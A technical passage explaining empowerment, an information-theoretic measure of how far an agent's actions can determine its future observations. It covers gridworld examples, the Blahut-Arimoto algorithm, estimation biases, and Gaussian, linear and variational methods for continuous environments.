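# Empowerment as the channel capacity from actions to future states, and the behavior it predicts

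## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent could determine what it will later observe. An agent is anything that acts and senses, such as an animal, a robot, a figure on a game board, or a program that issues commands and reads the replies. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. It models the world as a communication channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, and empowerment is the most information the agent could send itself through that channel. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes. A high value means that the agent has control, but doesn't show whether it uses that control well or would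 act to get more.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005 at the University of Hertfordshire. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they looked for a utility function (a rule that scores situations as better or worse) that would work for any organism or robot without being redesigned for every task. They started from things that people and animals seem to want whatever their other goals are. Money lets a person do more things, and high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. In the board game Othello, players call the number of moves open to them "mobility", and other things being equal they should seek more of it. The rule of thumb the researchers drew from these cases was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

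Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave a biological argument for this the same year in *Empowerment*. A single wrong action can kill an animal, but deaths give evolution only sparse feedback, because populations are too small for every behavior to have been tried in every situation. A general-purpose score that an animal could work out from its immediate surroundings would guide it in the situations evolution has not covered. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give an everyday example in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in sight, and they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without one. The idea that evolution produced creatures that behave as if they maximized empowerment is a hypothesis, and Salge and colleagues say that the work they survey does not settle it.

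Counting available moves, as in Othello, is a crude way to measure options because two moves may have the same result, and a move's result may vary. Information theory handles both complications, so the 2005 papers use it.

### The loop between agent and world

The model has three parts. The agent has a sensor, whose reading at time t is Sₜ, and an actuator, which carries out an action Aₜ. Everything else, including the agent's surroundings and the mechanics of its body, is the state of the world, Rₜ. At each step, the state of the world determines the sensor reading, the agent picks an action based on that reading, and the action and the current state together produce the next state. Sₜ can represent many sensors at once, and Aₜ can represent the actions of many actuators.

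A language-model agent in a software environment fits this scheme. The model picks an action, such as a tool call or a request to another program, receives a text response, and repeats. *PABU* (2026) formulates the agent as having no direct access to the software's hidden state. The agent therefore chooses each action based on its interaction history, which grows with every new observation, as in *Represented but Not Used* (2026).

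### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict.

The mutual information between X and Y is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If X is a fair coin toss, the mutual information is 1 bit when Y is an exact copy of X and 0 when Y is an independent toss.

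A channel is a table of probabilities p(y|x), which gives the chance of each output y for each input x. For example, if a two-position light switch puts the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, the row for each switch position contains 0.9 and 0.1.

How much information passes through that switch depends on how someone uses it. A person who sets it to "on" half the time gets 0.53 bits per use from switch to lamp. Someone who sets it to "on" nine times in ten gets only 0.21 bits, because the lamp's state was already fairly predictable, and a person who never touches it gets none. Channel capacity is the largest of these values over all input distributions p(x), written C = max I(X;Y), and for this switch it is 0.53 bits. It is a property of the switch and doesn't depend on who uses it. Richard Blahut published an iterative algorithm in 1972 that finds the capacity of channels with finitely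 many inputs and outputs.

Mutual information is symmetric and reflects correlation from any source, so it can be high even when x has no influence on y. For example, if someone carries an umbrella on wet days, their habits share a good deal of information with the weather but don't affect it. To measure control, the table p(y|x) must therefore record what happens when x is set from outside, with no common cause of x and y and no influence of y on x. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) ensures this with a thought experiment that disconnects the actuator from the sensor and drives it from a source of randomness unrelated to anything else in the system. Any trace of that randomness in a later sensor reading must have come through the actions.

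### The definition

The n-step empowerment of an agent is the capacity of the channel from its next n actions to what its sensor reads afterwards:

E = max I(A₁ … Aₙ ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum over p(a₁ … aₙ)

A₁ … Aₙ is a sequence of n actions, which the formula treats as a single input symbol. With five possible actions and n = 2, there are 25 such symbols. Sₜ₊ₙ, the output of the channel, is the sensor reading n steps from now. I is the number of bits of information that this reading provides about which sequence the agent carried out. The distribution p(a₁ … aₙ) gives the probability that the agent chooses each sequence. The maximum is taken over all such distributions, including ones that no sensible agent would follow, so empowerment does not depend on the agent's usual behavior. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues compared this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty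 shell" that is left.

Empowerment is easiest to understand as a count of the distinguishable outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. An agent with N such outcomes has log₂ N bits of empowerment, so two outcomes give 1 bit and three give about 1.585 bits.

Empowerment counts only results that the agent can distinguish. Suppose an agent has three courses of action, one that always leads to one state and two that always lead to another. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) use this case in *Variational Intrinsic Control* to show that the agent really has two options, so its empowerment is 1 bit, however it divides its choices between the two equivalent courses. Whether two results count as the same depends on what the sensor registers. As Klyubin and colleagues pointed out in 2005, turning a page with the left hand is the same action as turning it with the right for a sensor that reads the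 page number. For someone who can feel which hand moved, they are two different actions.

An agent's empowerment is 0 bits, the minimum, if it perceives the same result whatever it does. For example, a program that can issue a hundred commands has no empowerment if each one returns "permission denied" and its sensor reading contains only that reply. Klyubin and colleagues describe death in the same terms, since every action has the same effect once a predator has eaten the agent.

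When outcomes are random, actions are compared by their probability distributions over results. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. A coin toss decides which is where, and the agent can go left, go right, or visit a spot that holds a clue. Before it sees the clue, going left and going right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock. Because these two actions have the same distribution, the agent effectively has two actions rather than three, and its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave and every further action returns the same observation, so its empowerment falls to 0.

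Randomness lowers empowerment only where it makes the results of different actions overlap. An action that leads at random to any of ten observations still counts as a full option if no other action leads to those ten, because the capacity measures how well the result identifies the action. An agent can therefore have high empowerment and still be unable to predict exactly what it will observe next.

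### Counting cells on an open grid

Klyubin and colleagues' first worked example was an infinite square grid. At each step, the agent can move to any of the four neighboring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its exact position. Nothing is random, so the action sequence determines the final position and H(S|A) = 0. Empowerment is then the maximum entropy of the final position. Entropy is highest when all reachable cells are equally likely, so empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of reachable cells.

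In n steps the agent can reach every cell that is n or fewer steps away, since it can use up spare steps by staying put. There is one cell at distance 0 and there are 4k cells at each distance k from 1 to n, so the agent can reach 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

| Steps n | Action sequences (5ⁿ) | Reachable cells (2n² + 2n + 1) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
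| 2 | 25 | 13 | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits |

The middle columns differ because action sequences that end in the same cell count as one result, so the 3,125 five-step sequences produce only 61 results. The two-step row also shows why the definition needs a maximum. If the agent chose evenly among the 25 sequences, it would end where it started five times in 25, by staying put twice or by stepping out and back in any of the four directions. It would reach each of the four cells two steps away in a straight line only once in 25. The final position would then give 3.54 bits of information about the actions. To get the full 3.70 bits, the agent must favor sequences that lead to rarely visited cells until it reaches all 13 cells equally often.

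### What the definition leaves open

Computing a value from this definition requires several choices, which can change the result greatly.

The horizon n sets how many steps ahead the measure looks. An agent on the open grid and one at the center of a closed three-by-three room can both reach five cells in one step, so both score 2.32 bits. In two steps, the agent in the room can reach only its nine cells and scores 3.17 bits, against 3.70 on the open grid, and the gap widens at longer horizons. Anything beyond the horizon has no effect on the value. If the horizon is very long, however, every position can score the same. In a maze of 100 cells with a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, the maximum for that maze, and the measure no longer separates good positions from bad ones. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy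 of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful to find any structure in the world.

The output of the channel can be the sensor reading or the full state of the world. The original definition, from the 2005 papers, deliberately uses the sensor. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make one particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any result, the patient will never know of this ability, and the original definition doesn't count it. A definition based on the full state does. Suppose an agent controls three on/off switches and sees only a lamp that depends on one of them. It has 3 bits of empowerment over the state and 1 bit over its observations. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves that capacity over the state exceeds capacity over the observation by at most the greatest uncertainty about the state that can remain after the observation. In the example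 that is 2 bits, for the settings of the two switches that don't affect the lamp.

A designer can also narrow the sensor to the parts of the future state that matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a matrix that selects the components the agent seeks to control. The choice of sensor can determine the result. In a widely used software version of the T-shaped maze, each observation combines the agent's position, the reward and the clue, giving 24 possible observations. Every action then leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. Wilson and colleagues had to reduce the maze to four observations before the measure produced interesting results.

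A sensor that records too much makes empowerment the same in every state, as an overlong horizon does. If the reading includes a memory of every action taken, all action sequences are distinguishable, and empowerment is always the logarithm of their number. This is a practical problem for language-model agents, whose history normally contains their own past commands. If the whole history counts as the observation, an agent with 100 possible commands that all return "permission denied" has log₂ 100 bits of empowerment. The observation should include only what the environment returns.

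When actions and sensor readings are continuous, measuring empowerment also requires choosing the sensor's resolution. A perfectly exact reading could carry unlimited detail, so the capacity can be infinite without noise or a limit on resolution, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes. Values from two continuous systems are comparable only if both use the same conventions.

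The original definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without responding to what it observes. In a closed-loop version, each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far. Feedback doesn't change which final states the agent can reach in a deterministic world with a known starting state, because the agent can predict every observation. Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that feedback would also matter little in most other scenarios, while requiring much more computation.

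Experiments by Gregor and colleagues are strong evidence against that guess when the environment is noisy. They trained agents on grids where the environment pushes them in a random direction after each step, and estimated how many different states each agent could reliably reach. On a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, with 25 steps, the agent that committed to its actions in advance reached the equivalent of 4.7 states (2.2 bits), while the agent that could react reached 45.9 (5.5 bits). When actions are fixed in advance, the random pushes make the agent's position harder to predict, and this uncertainty grows with the number of steps.

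A second grid, an open square joined to a narrow corridor, shows that the open-loop figure can also rank places wrongly. Cells in the square alternate in a chessboard pattern between allowing only sideways moves and allowing only vertical ones. A forbidden move throws the agent into a corner of the corridor, from which it seldom escapes. Allowed moves sometimes fail, so an agent that does not observe its position soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Gregor and colleagues computed the exact open-loop values for one to six steps. The values in the square were low and fell as the sequences got longer, and the highest values were in the corridor, next to that corner. The open-loop figure ignores the agent's ability to check its position after each move, which lets it cross the square safely and gives it far more places to go there. Language-model agents also read each reply before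 issuing the next command, so the open-loop figure is likely to understate their control wherever replies are hard to predict.

The usual formula for the closed-loop case, introduced by Philippe Capdepuy, replaces mutual information with directed information. This is a sum over time steps of the number of bits that the actions so far provide about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already provided. Abel and colleagues take it as the more general definition. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) applies it to the entire path of states. In that form it is never smaller than the open-loop value for the final state, because the policies it covers include blind sequences and the path includes the final state. Switching from endpoint to path can itself raise the value.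 On the open grid, each of the 3,125 five-step sequences traces a different path, so the path version gives 11.61 bits, while the endpoint version gives 5.93. Which version better measures control depends on whether different routes to the same place should count as different options.

### Having control, using it and seeking it

Empowerment scores a situation. The distribution over action sequences that achieves the maximum is used to calculate the score and does not predict how the agent will behave. Wilson and colleagues use an example from their co-author Polani. A football player with the ball has high potential empowerment because the ball could go almost anywhere next. In front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one option worth taking, so the control the player actually exercises, in the information-theoretic sense, is small.

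*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) studies effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy an agent actually follows. Effective empowerment can never exceed the capacity of the same channel. By this measure, an agent with a single fixed plan exercises no control, even if it acts flawlessly. For example, an agent in the T-shaped maze that likes cheese and reasons well will always visit the clue first. Because its first action is certain, the resulting state provides no information about it, and the mutual information at that step is 0 bits.

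Potential control can also be worthless to whoever has it, because the formula doesn't include goals. One bit of influence over the color of a menu bar counts as much as one bit of influence over whether a patient gets the right drug. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct environments in which an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment chooses an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have, rather than one that would let the person attain any of those goals. Similarly, scrambling the labels on a keyboard leaves the channel capacity unchanged, because each key still produces its own letter, but a typist who relies on the labels can no longer type what they intend.

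Empowerment maximization is a rule of choosing actions that lead to states of higher empowerment. In its simplest form, the agent calculates the empowerment of the state each available action would lead to, and takes the action with the highest result. Having empowerment is different from wanting it, since a prisoner who longs for freedom may have almost none, while an agent with a great deal may not care about losing it. A maximizer moves to a state with many options but doesn't try them out for the sake of it. Unless something changes, it has no reason to leave. Salge and colleagues conclude that a maximizer will not seek out a goal its designer cares about if that goal lies in a state with few options.

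The rule also guides behavior only when empowerment differs between the states an agent can reach. On the open grid, every cell has the same empowerment, 5.93 bits at five steps, so an empowerment maximizer there has no reason to prefer one move to another.

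## Computing empowerment exactly in small environments

On the open grid, empowerment was the logarithm of the number of cells the agent could reach. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that the same rule holds in every deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one result. The agent attains this value by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among these sequences with equal probability.

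A program therefore needs only a search. It tries every action from the current state and lists the distinct states that result. It repeats this from every state on the list until it has taken n steps, then counts the distinct sensor readings that the final states produce. Before the last step, it should merge states only if they are identical, because two different states that give the same reading now may lead to different readings later.

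Merging action sequences that reach the same cell avoids nearly all of the computation. Ten steps on the open grid allow 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 action sequences, but these end in only 221 cells, so empowerment is log₂ 221 ≈ 7.79 bits. A program that merges after every step finds those cells by checking 3,350 single moves.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When results are random, different actions can sometimes lead to the same result, so counting results no longer gives the correct empowerment. The calculation needs the channel table p(s|a), with a row for each action sequence a and a column for each final reading s. Given the one-step probabilities, a program can fill in a row by starting from the current state and updating the state probabilities after each action.

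It then has to find the distribution p(a) that gives the most mutual information. Blahut's 1972 algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto published independently in the same year, does this by repeated reweighting:

1. Give each of the m action sequences the same probability, p(a) = 1/m.
2. Compute how often each result occurs overall: q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a), summed over the sequences.
3. Score each sequence by D(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / q(s)], summed over the results. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the sequence's own results and the overall mix, and it is high for sequences that lead to otherwise rare results.
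4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power D(a). Add up the products to get a total Z, and divide each product by Z so that the new probabilities sum to 1.
5. The capacity lies between log₂ Z and the largest D(a). Stop if these two bounds are close enough, and otherwise go back to step 2 with the new probabilities.

The starting distribution need not be uniform, but every sequence needs some probability, because multiplication can't revive a zero.

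The upper bound follows from another definition of capacity, which Ji and colleagues use to describe empowerment as a radius. For any reference distribution over results, the largest divergence between an action's results and the reference is at least the capacity, and it equals the capacity for the best choice of reference. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) applies the algorithm to disagreements between classification models and stops it when the gap between the two bounds falls below a tolerance. Salge and colleagues describe a looser rule, stopping when the estimate changes little between rounds. That rule is riskier because a slowly converging estimate can change little per round while it is still some way from the answer.

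### A noisy example

Suppose an agent has two actions. "Left" always reaches state L. "Right" reaches state R half the time and L otherwise. If the agent chooses each action half the time, it ends in L three times in four, and the final state provides 0.311 bits of information about the action.

The scores at this point are D(left) = log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.415 and D(right) = ½ log₂ (0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.25) = 0.208. Step 4 multiplies the two probabilities by 1.333 and 1.155, which gives 0.667 and 0.577. After division by their total, 1.244, the probability of "right" has dropped from 0.5 to 0.464. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

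| Updates made | Probability of "right" | D(left), the upper bound | D(right) | log₂ Z, the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.319 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.321 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.323 | 0.321 | 0.322 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The capacity is log₂ 1.25 = 0.322 bits, so this agent has the equivalent of 1.25 distinguishable outcomes.

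The best distribution uses the unreliable action, "right", less often because each use adds a coin toss that the agent doesn't control, which subtracts 1 bit. Choosing "right" more often also raises the entropy of the result, so the best probability balances the two effects. At a probability of 0.5 the difference is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and at 0.4 it is 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. Below 0.4, the entropy falls faster than the amount subtracted.

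At the optimum, both actions have the same score, equal to the capacity. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024) explains that in every channel, the optimal distribution gives each action it uses a score (divergence) equal to the capacity, and no unused action has a higher one. Suppose the agent also had an action "hesitate", which reached R one time in four. Its score would be only 0.011 bits, below the capacity, so the optimal distribution would never use it.

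The number of rounds depends on the channel. In the example, each round removes about three eighths of the remaining error in the probability of "right". In a deterministic world, a single update from the uniform start gives an optimal distribution. This is because the update weights each sequence by 1 divided by the number of sequences that share its end state, as *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) shows. Among the 25 two-step sequences on the open grid, for example, the five that return to the start together get the same weight as one straight-line sequence. The algorithm therefore typically needed only three or four rounds, even with a tolerance of 10⁻¹², in the deterministic four-room gridworld in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022).

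### The cost of a longer horizon

Each round goes through the whole table, and the table grows exponentially with the horizon. If moves on the open grid sometimes failed, a ten-step table would have 9,765,625 rows and 221 columns, or about 2.2 billion entries. An eleventh step would multiply the number of rows by five. In the deterministic grid, that step adds only 0.26 bits of empowerment, because empowerment there is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, and that number grows with the square of the horizon.

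The program also has to repeat the calculation for every state it scores. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, computed empowerment for an agent on a 5-by-5 grid with two food sources, each of which may be empty. A state in their model combines the agent's position, its energy level and its degree of belief that each source is full, for a total of 93,775 combinations. Empowerment has no recursive form that would let the program compute a state's value from the values of its neighbors, as many planning methods do. The program therefore has to solve each state separately, which took about 50 rounds per state in their case.

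More computing power extends the horizon only a little. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026) ran the algorithm on graphics processors in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel using a Parallelized Blahut-Arimoto Algorithm*, for a channel that loses some of a message's bits without marking where. They handled 31-bit messages, or 2.1 billion possible inputs, partly by recomputing table entries from smaller tables instead of storing them all. Earlier researchers had managed 17 bits and then 28. For an agent with five actions, 2.1 billion inputs would cover all action sequences of 13 steps, but not 14.

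Closed-loop empowerment is even harder to compute, because the inputs are policies that can respond to each new state. On a 5-by-5 grid with five actions, there are 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) policies that assign one action to each cell. Ji and colleagues sampled policies for each starting cell by drawing 500 random reward functions and finding the best policy for each. They then ran Blahut-Arimoto on those policies until the capacity gap was 10⁻⁶. The result has that precision for the sampled policies, but for the full set it is a lower bound that tightens as the sample grows.

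### Exact and approximate shortcuts

In a deterministic world, a program can merge sequences that reach the same state without introducing error. In a noisy one, it can do so for two partial sequences only if they give the same probability distribution over states. If each move on the open grid fails one time in ten, independently of the others, that distribution depends only on how many times each action occurs, so the 9,765,625 ten-step sequences fall into 1,001 groups. Walls make the order matter too, because going up and then right may be possible where going right and then up is not.

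A program can also drop any action whose results match a random mixture of other actions' results. For example, it can drop "hesitate" because tossing a coin between "left" and "right" has the same effect. Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal solution never needs such an action.

Merging sequences that usually end in the same place is only an approximation in a noisy world, because one may be much more reliable than the other. Sampling sequences, or keeping only a promising few, is approximate in any world. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses sparse sampling for speed in deterministic worlds, and pruned versions for games build long sequences from a few selected short ones. If the table entries are correct, these methods cannot overestimate empowerment, because leaving out an option never increases the maximum.

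The underestimate can also be larger for some states than for others. On the open grid, only one ten-step sequence reaches the cell ten steps straight up, and a random sample of a million sequences has about a one in ten chance of including it. Sampling therefore lowers the estimate more for states whose options depend on precise plans, which can change which state ranks highest.

### Estimating the table by counting

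Often nobody knows the probabilities in advance, so they must be estimated from trials. Klyubin and colleagues suggest probing the channel with independent random actions and then applying Blahut's algorithm. The simplest estimate of p(s|a) is the share of trials of a that ended in s. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* computes maximum empowerment in text games by counting results in sampled trajectories and running Blahut's algorithm until the information changes by less than 10⁻⁶ bits. That threshold applies only to the numerical solution, and errors in the estimated probabilities can be far larger.

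With few trials, chance differences between actions look like control. In the example with "left" and "right", suppose someone tries each action once. Half the time "right" reaches R, so both actions appear perfectly reliable and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise both reach L and the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, compared with the true value of 0.322. It falls to 0.411 bits with two trials of each action and 0.359 with four.

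If the trials are fair samples of each action's results, the estimated empowerment is on average at least as high as the true value. For any fixed p(a), mutual information is a convex function of the channel table, so random errors in the table do not lower it on average. The maximum over p(a) is also convex in the table, so the same is true of empowerment.

The error can be extreme when there are many actions. Suppose an agent has 100 commands, and each returns one of ten replies at random, whatever the command, so its true empowerment is 0. If someone tries each command once, every command seems to have a single fixed reply, and all ten replies will almost certainly appear. The estimate is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the highest value possible with ten replies. Shuffling the replies among the commands and recalculating reveals the error, because the shuffled data also give 3.32 bits.

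More trials shrink the error slowly. For m actions with no effect, n possible replies and k trials of each action, an even choice of actions appears to give a false signal of about (m − 1)(n − 1) / (2mk ln 2) bits when k is large. For the 100 commands this is about 6.4/k bits, so 100 trials of each, or 10,000 in all, still leave an error of 0.06 bits. The capacity estimate is higher still, because the algorithm gives more weight to the actions whose results differ most by chance.

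Direct counting is impractical over long horizons, since trying every ten-step sequence on the grid 100 times would take almost a billion runs. If the agent can observe the full state, it can instead estimate the one-step probabilities and chain them together. On a 25-cell grid with five actions, trying each action 100 times in each cell takes only 12,500 moves, although small errors in these estimates can build up over many steps. Both approaches need results that recur often enough to count, so counting fails on text, where almost every reply is new.

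## Estimating empowerment in continuous and high-dimensional environments

A robot's joint angles never repeat exactly, and two camera images of the same scene differ in thousands of pixels, so a table counting how often each outcome occurs would have about one entry per trial. Estimators for these environments instead use a fitted probability distribution, a matrix or a neural network.

Empowerment estimates in continuous environments also need noise, because without it every action normally leads to a different end point and empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. For this reason, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, add a little Gaussian noise to deterministic simulations and interpret it as the limited resolution of the agent's actions or sensors. The researcher chooses how much noise to add, and a large enough amount can change which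 states score highest. *C-STEP* (2026) writes the capacity of a deterministic agent with added noise as the largest achievable entropy of the next state minus a term that depends only on the noise. So as long as the noise is small compared with the effects of the actions, increasing it lowers every state's value equally and doesn't change their ranking.

### Monte Carlo estimation with a learned model

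Jung and colleagues kept the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm but replaced its table of probabilities with Gaussian processes, a regression method that returns a mean prediction and a variance for each input. Their method takes a finite set of actions and a record of single moves, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. From this record, it fits a separate Gaussian process for each combination of action and state coordinate to predict how much that action will change that coordinate. A pendulum described by its angle and angular velocity, with five possible torques, needs ten Gaussian processes.

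To look several steps ahead, the program predicts the state after the first action, treats the mean of that prediction as the actual state, and predicts the next state from there. This gives each action sequence a Gaussian distribution over final states. The program draws samples from each distribution and calculates how probable each sample would have been under every other sequence. Averages over these samples replace the sums in the score D(a), and the reweighting proceeds as in the discrete case. The program outputs an estimate of the capacity and the distribution over action sequences that achieves it.

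The method assumes that the results of each action sequence follow a single Gaussian distribution, with independent errors in each coordinate. This assumption fails for a ball that might roll off either side of a ridge, because a single Gaussian would put the ball's most likely position on the ridge.

Chaining the mean predictions causes another error, because it discards the uncertainty from earlier steps. Suppose a coordinate picks up independent noise of variance 1 at each of five steps. The true variance at the end is 5, but the chained prediction has a variance of only 1. This makes action sequences look easier to tell apart than they are, and can inflate the estimate by up to ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits. Jung and colleagues considered the error negligible for their horizons, typically three or five steps. Their assumption is reasonable when the noise is tiny and the action sequences remain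 distinguishable either way, but not in a very noisy system.

The main limitation is the amount of computation, which grows with the square of the number of action sequences. With five actions, three steps and 100 samples per sequence, the program calculates about 1.6 million probabilities for a single state. With five steps instead of three, it calculates nearly a billion.

*Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2012) also tests a method that doesn't assume Gaussian outcomes. It divides the state space into bins and counts the samples that land in each. On the pendulum, using 36 bins for the angle and ignoring the speed gave a crude map of empowerment. Adding 20 bins for the speed made the map resemble the Gaussian one, but took even more computation.

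### The linear Gaussian channel

Salge and colleagues avoided listing action sequences altogether by assuming that the final state depends linearly on the actions:

s′ = Ta + z

Here a is a list of n continuous actions, such as four successive torques, T is a matrix that converts them into changes in the final state, and z is Gaussian noise. What the system would do without any action adds only a constant, which can be ignored because it carries no information about the actions. The method also needs a limit P on the average squared size of the actions, because an agent that could push arbitrarily hard could make any number of results distinguishable. P is called a "power" limit, but it need not correspond to physical power.

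The calculation for one state has four steps:

1. Find T, either by differentiating known equations of motion or by regression on trial action sequences and their results.
2. Divide each sensor coordinate by the standard deviation of its noise, so that the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of T. This standard matrix operation finds combinations of actions that move the final state in independent directions, and the singular value σᵢ is the amplification in direction i.
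4. Treat each direction as a separate channel, and divide the budget into shares Pᵢ that maximize the total capacity, C = Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ).

The best way to divide the power P among the channels is called water-filling. Adding a little power to channel i increases capacity in proportion to σᵢ²/(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ), so each channel gives diminishing returns. At the optimum, all channels in use must give the same return, since otherwise moving power from one to another would increase capacity. So Pᵢ = ν − 1/σᵢ², or zero if that is negative, where ν is chosen so that the Pᵢ add up to P. The power is distributed like water poured into a vessel whose floor has height 1/σᵢ² at position i, with ν as the water level.

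Suppose the squared singular values are 4 and 1 and the budget is 1. The floors are at 0.25 and 1, and the water level is (1 + 0.25 + 1)/2 = 1.125. The first channel therefore gets 0.875 and the second gets 0.125. The capacity is ½ log₂ 4.5 + ½ log₂ 1.125 = 1.085 + 0.085 = 1.17 bits. An even split would give 1.08 bits, and putting everything into the first channel would give 1.16. With a budget of 0.75 or less, the second channel gets nothing.

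Salge and colleagues print the formula with σᵢ where the standard one has σᵢ², as do two later papers in this family, from 2020 and 2024. A reimplementation needs the square because T scales the size of an action by σᵢ and therefore scales its power by σᵢ².

The budget can change which state ranks highest. The table compares state A, from the example above, with a state B in which the agent controls only one direction, with a squared singular value of 5:

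| Power budget | State A (4 and 1) | State B (5 only) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 1 | 1.17 bits | 1.29 bits |
| 5 | 2.64 bits | 2.35 bits |

An agent with little power gains most from one strongly amplified direction, but with enough power it gains more from having two. Salge and colleagues saw this kind of reversal on their pendulum. With time steps of 0.7 seconds, allowing more power created a new ridge of high empowerment around the hanging position. Only the ratio of power to noise matters, so reducing the noise has the same effect. This is why *C-STEP*'s reassurance applies only to small noise.

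The pendulum also shows that the method needs little information about the system. Only one entry in the three-step matrix varies from state to state. It describes how the first torque affects the final speed, and it depends on the pendulum's angle and speed because the effect of gravity does. With fewer than three steps, no entry would vary, and empowerment would be the same in every state.

Salge and colleagues compared the resulting maps with those from the two Monte Carlo methods. For a weak pendulum, all the methods gave low empowerment to the hanging position and high empowerment to the upright position and a path between the two. For more than two steps, a full map took days with the Monte Carlo methods and less than a second with the matrix method. They didn't report a numerical error for the matrix method, because the power budget and time step in one method have no exact counterparts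 in the others. The comparison therefore supports the general shape of the map but not the individual values.

When T came from regression on 625 trial sequences that covered five torque levels evenly at each of four steps, the map closely resembled the one from the equations. With 625 random sequences, the map was so noisy that a controller guided by it usually failed to balance the pendulum.

The linear assumption fails at collisions. If a push moves a ball freely only until it hits a wall, no single matrix describes the result. Salge and colleagues warn that the error can become uncontrollably large. Long time steps and large budgets also make the approximation worse by taking the system further from the point where the matrix is accurate.

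In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) made it practical to estimate empowerment over long horizons. They calculated the path the system would follow without any action, then multiplied the local derivatives along it to find how a small push at each moment would change the final state. This let them cover half a second of pendulum motion in steps of one millisecond, or 500 actions, which is far too many to list every possible sequence. When they repeatedly halved the time step for three pendulum states, the estimates converged. The method assumes that both the actions and the noise are small, so it describes an agent that can only nudge the system.

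Two papers from 2026 use the same approach. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* applies it to several agents at once, with the sensor matrix in front of T. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* proposes a single distribution of actions for both measuring empowerment and acting, whereas these controllers use a separate distribution for each.

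### The variational bound

Neither approach works on camera images, because a program can't fit a Gaussian process to each pixel or assume that pixels respond linearly to actions. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende avoided predicting the future state by training a neural network to guess the actions from their result.

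Their starting point is the symmetry of mutual information. The information between an action sequence a and the final state s′, given the current state s, is

I(a; s′ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s′, s)

The first term is the uncertainty about the actions beforehand, which is easy to calculate because the program itself chooses the distribution. The second is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the final state. It equals the average of −log p(a | s′, s), where p is the true probability of the actions given the result, and this probability is unknown. A decoder q(a | s′, s), the network that does the guessing, takes its place. The average of −log q is never smaller than the average of −log p, because their difference is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. Substituting q therefore overstates the remaining uncertainty and understates the information:

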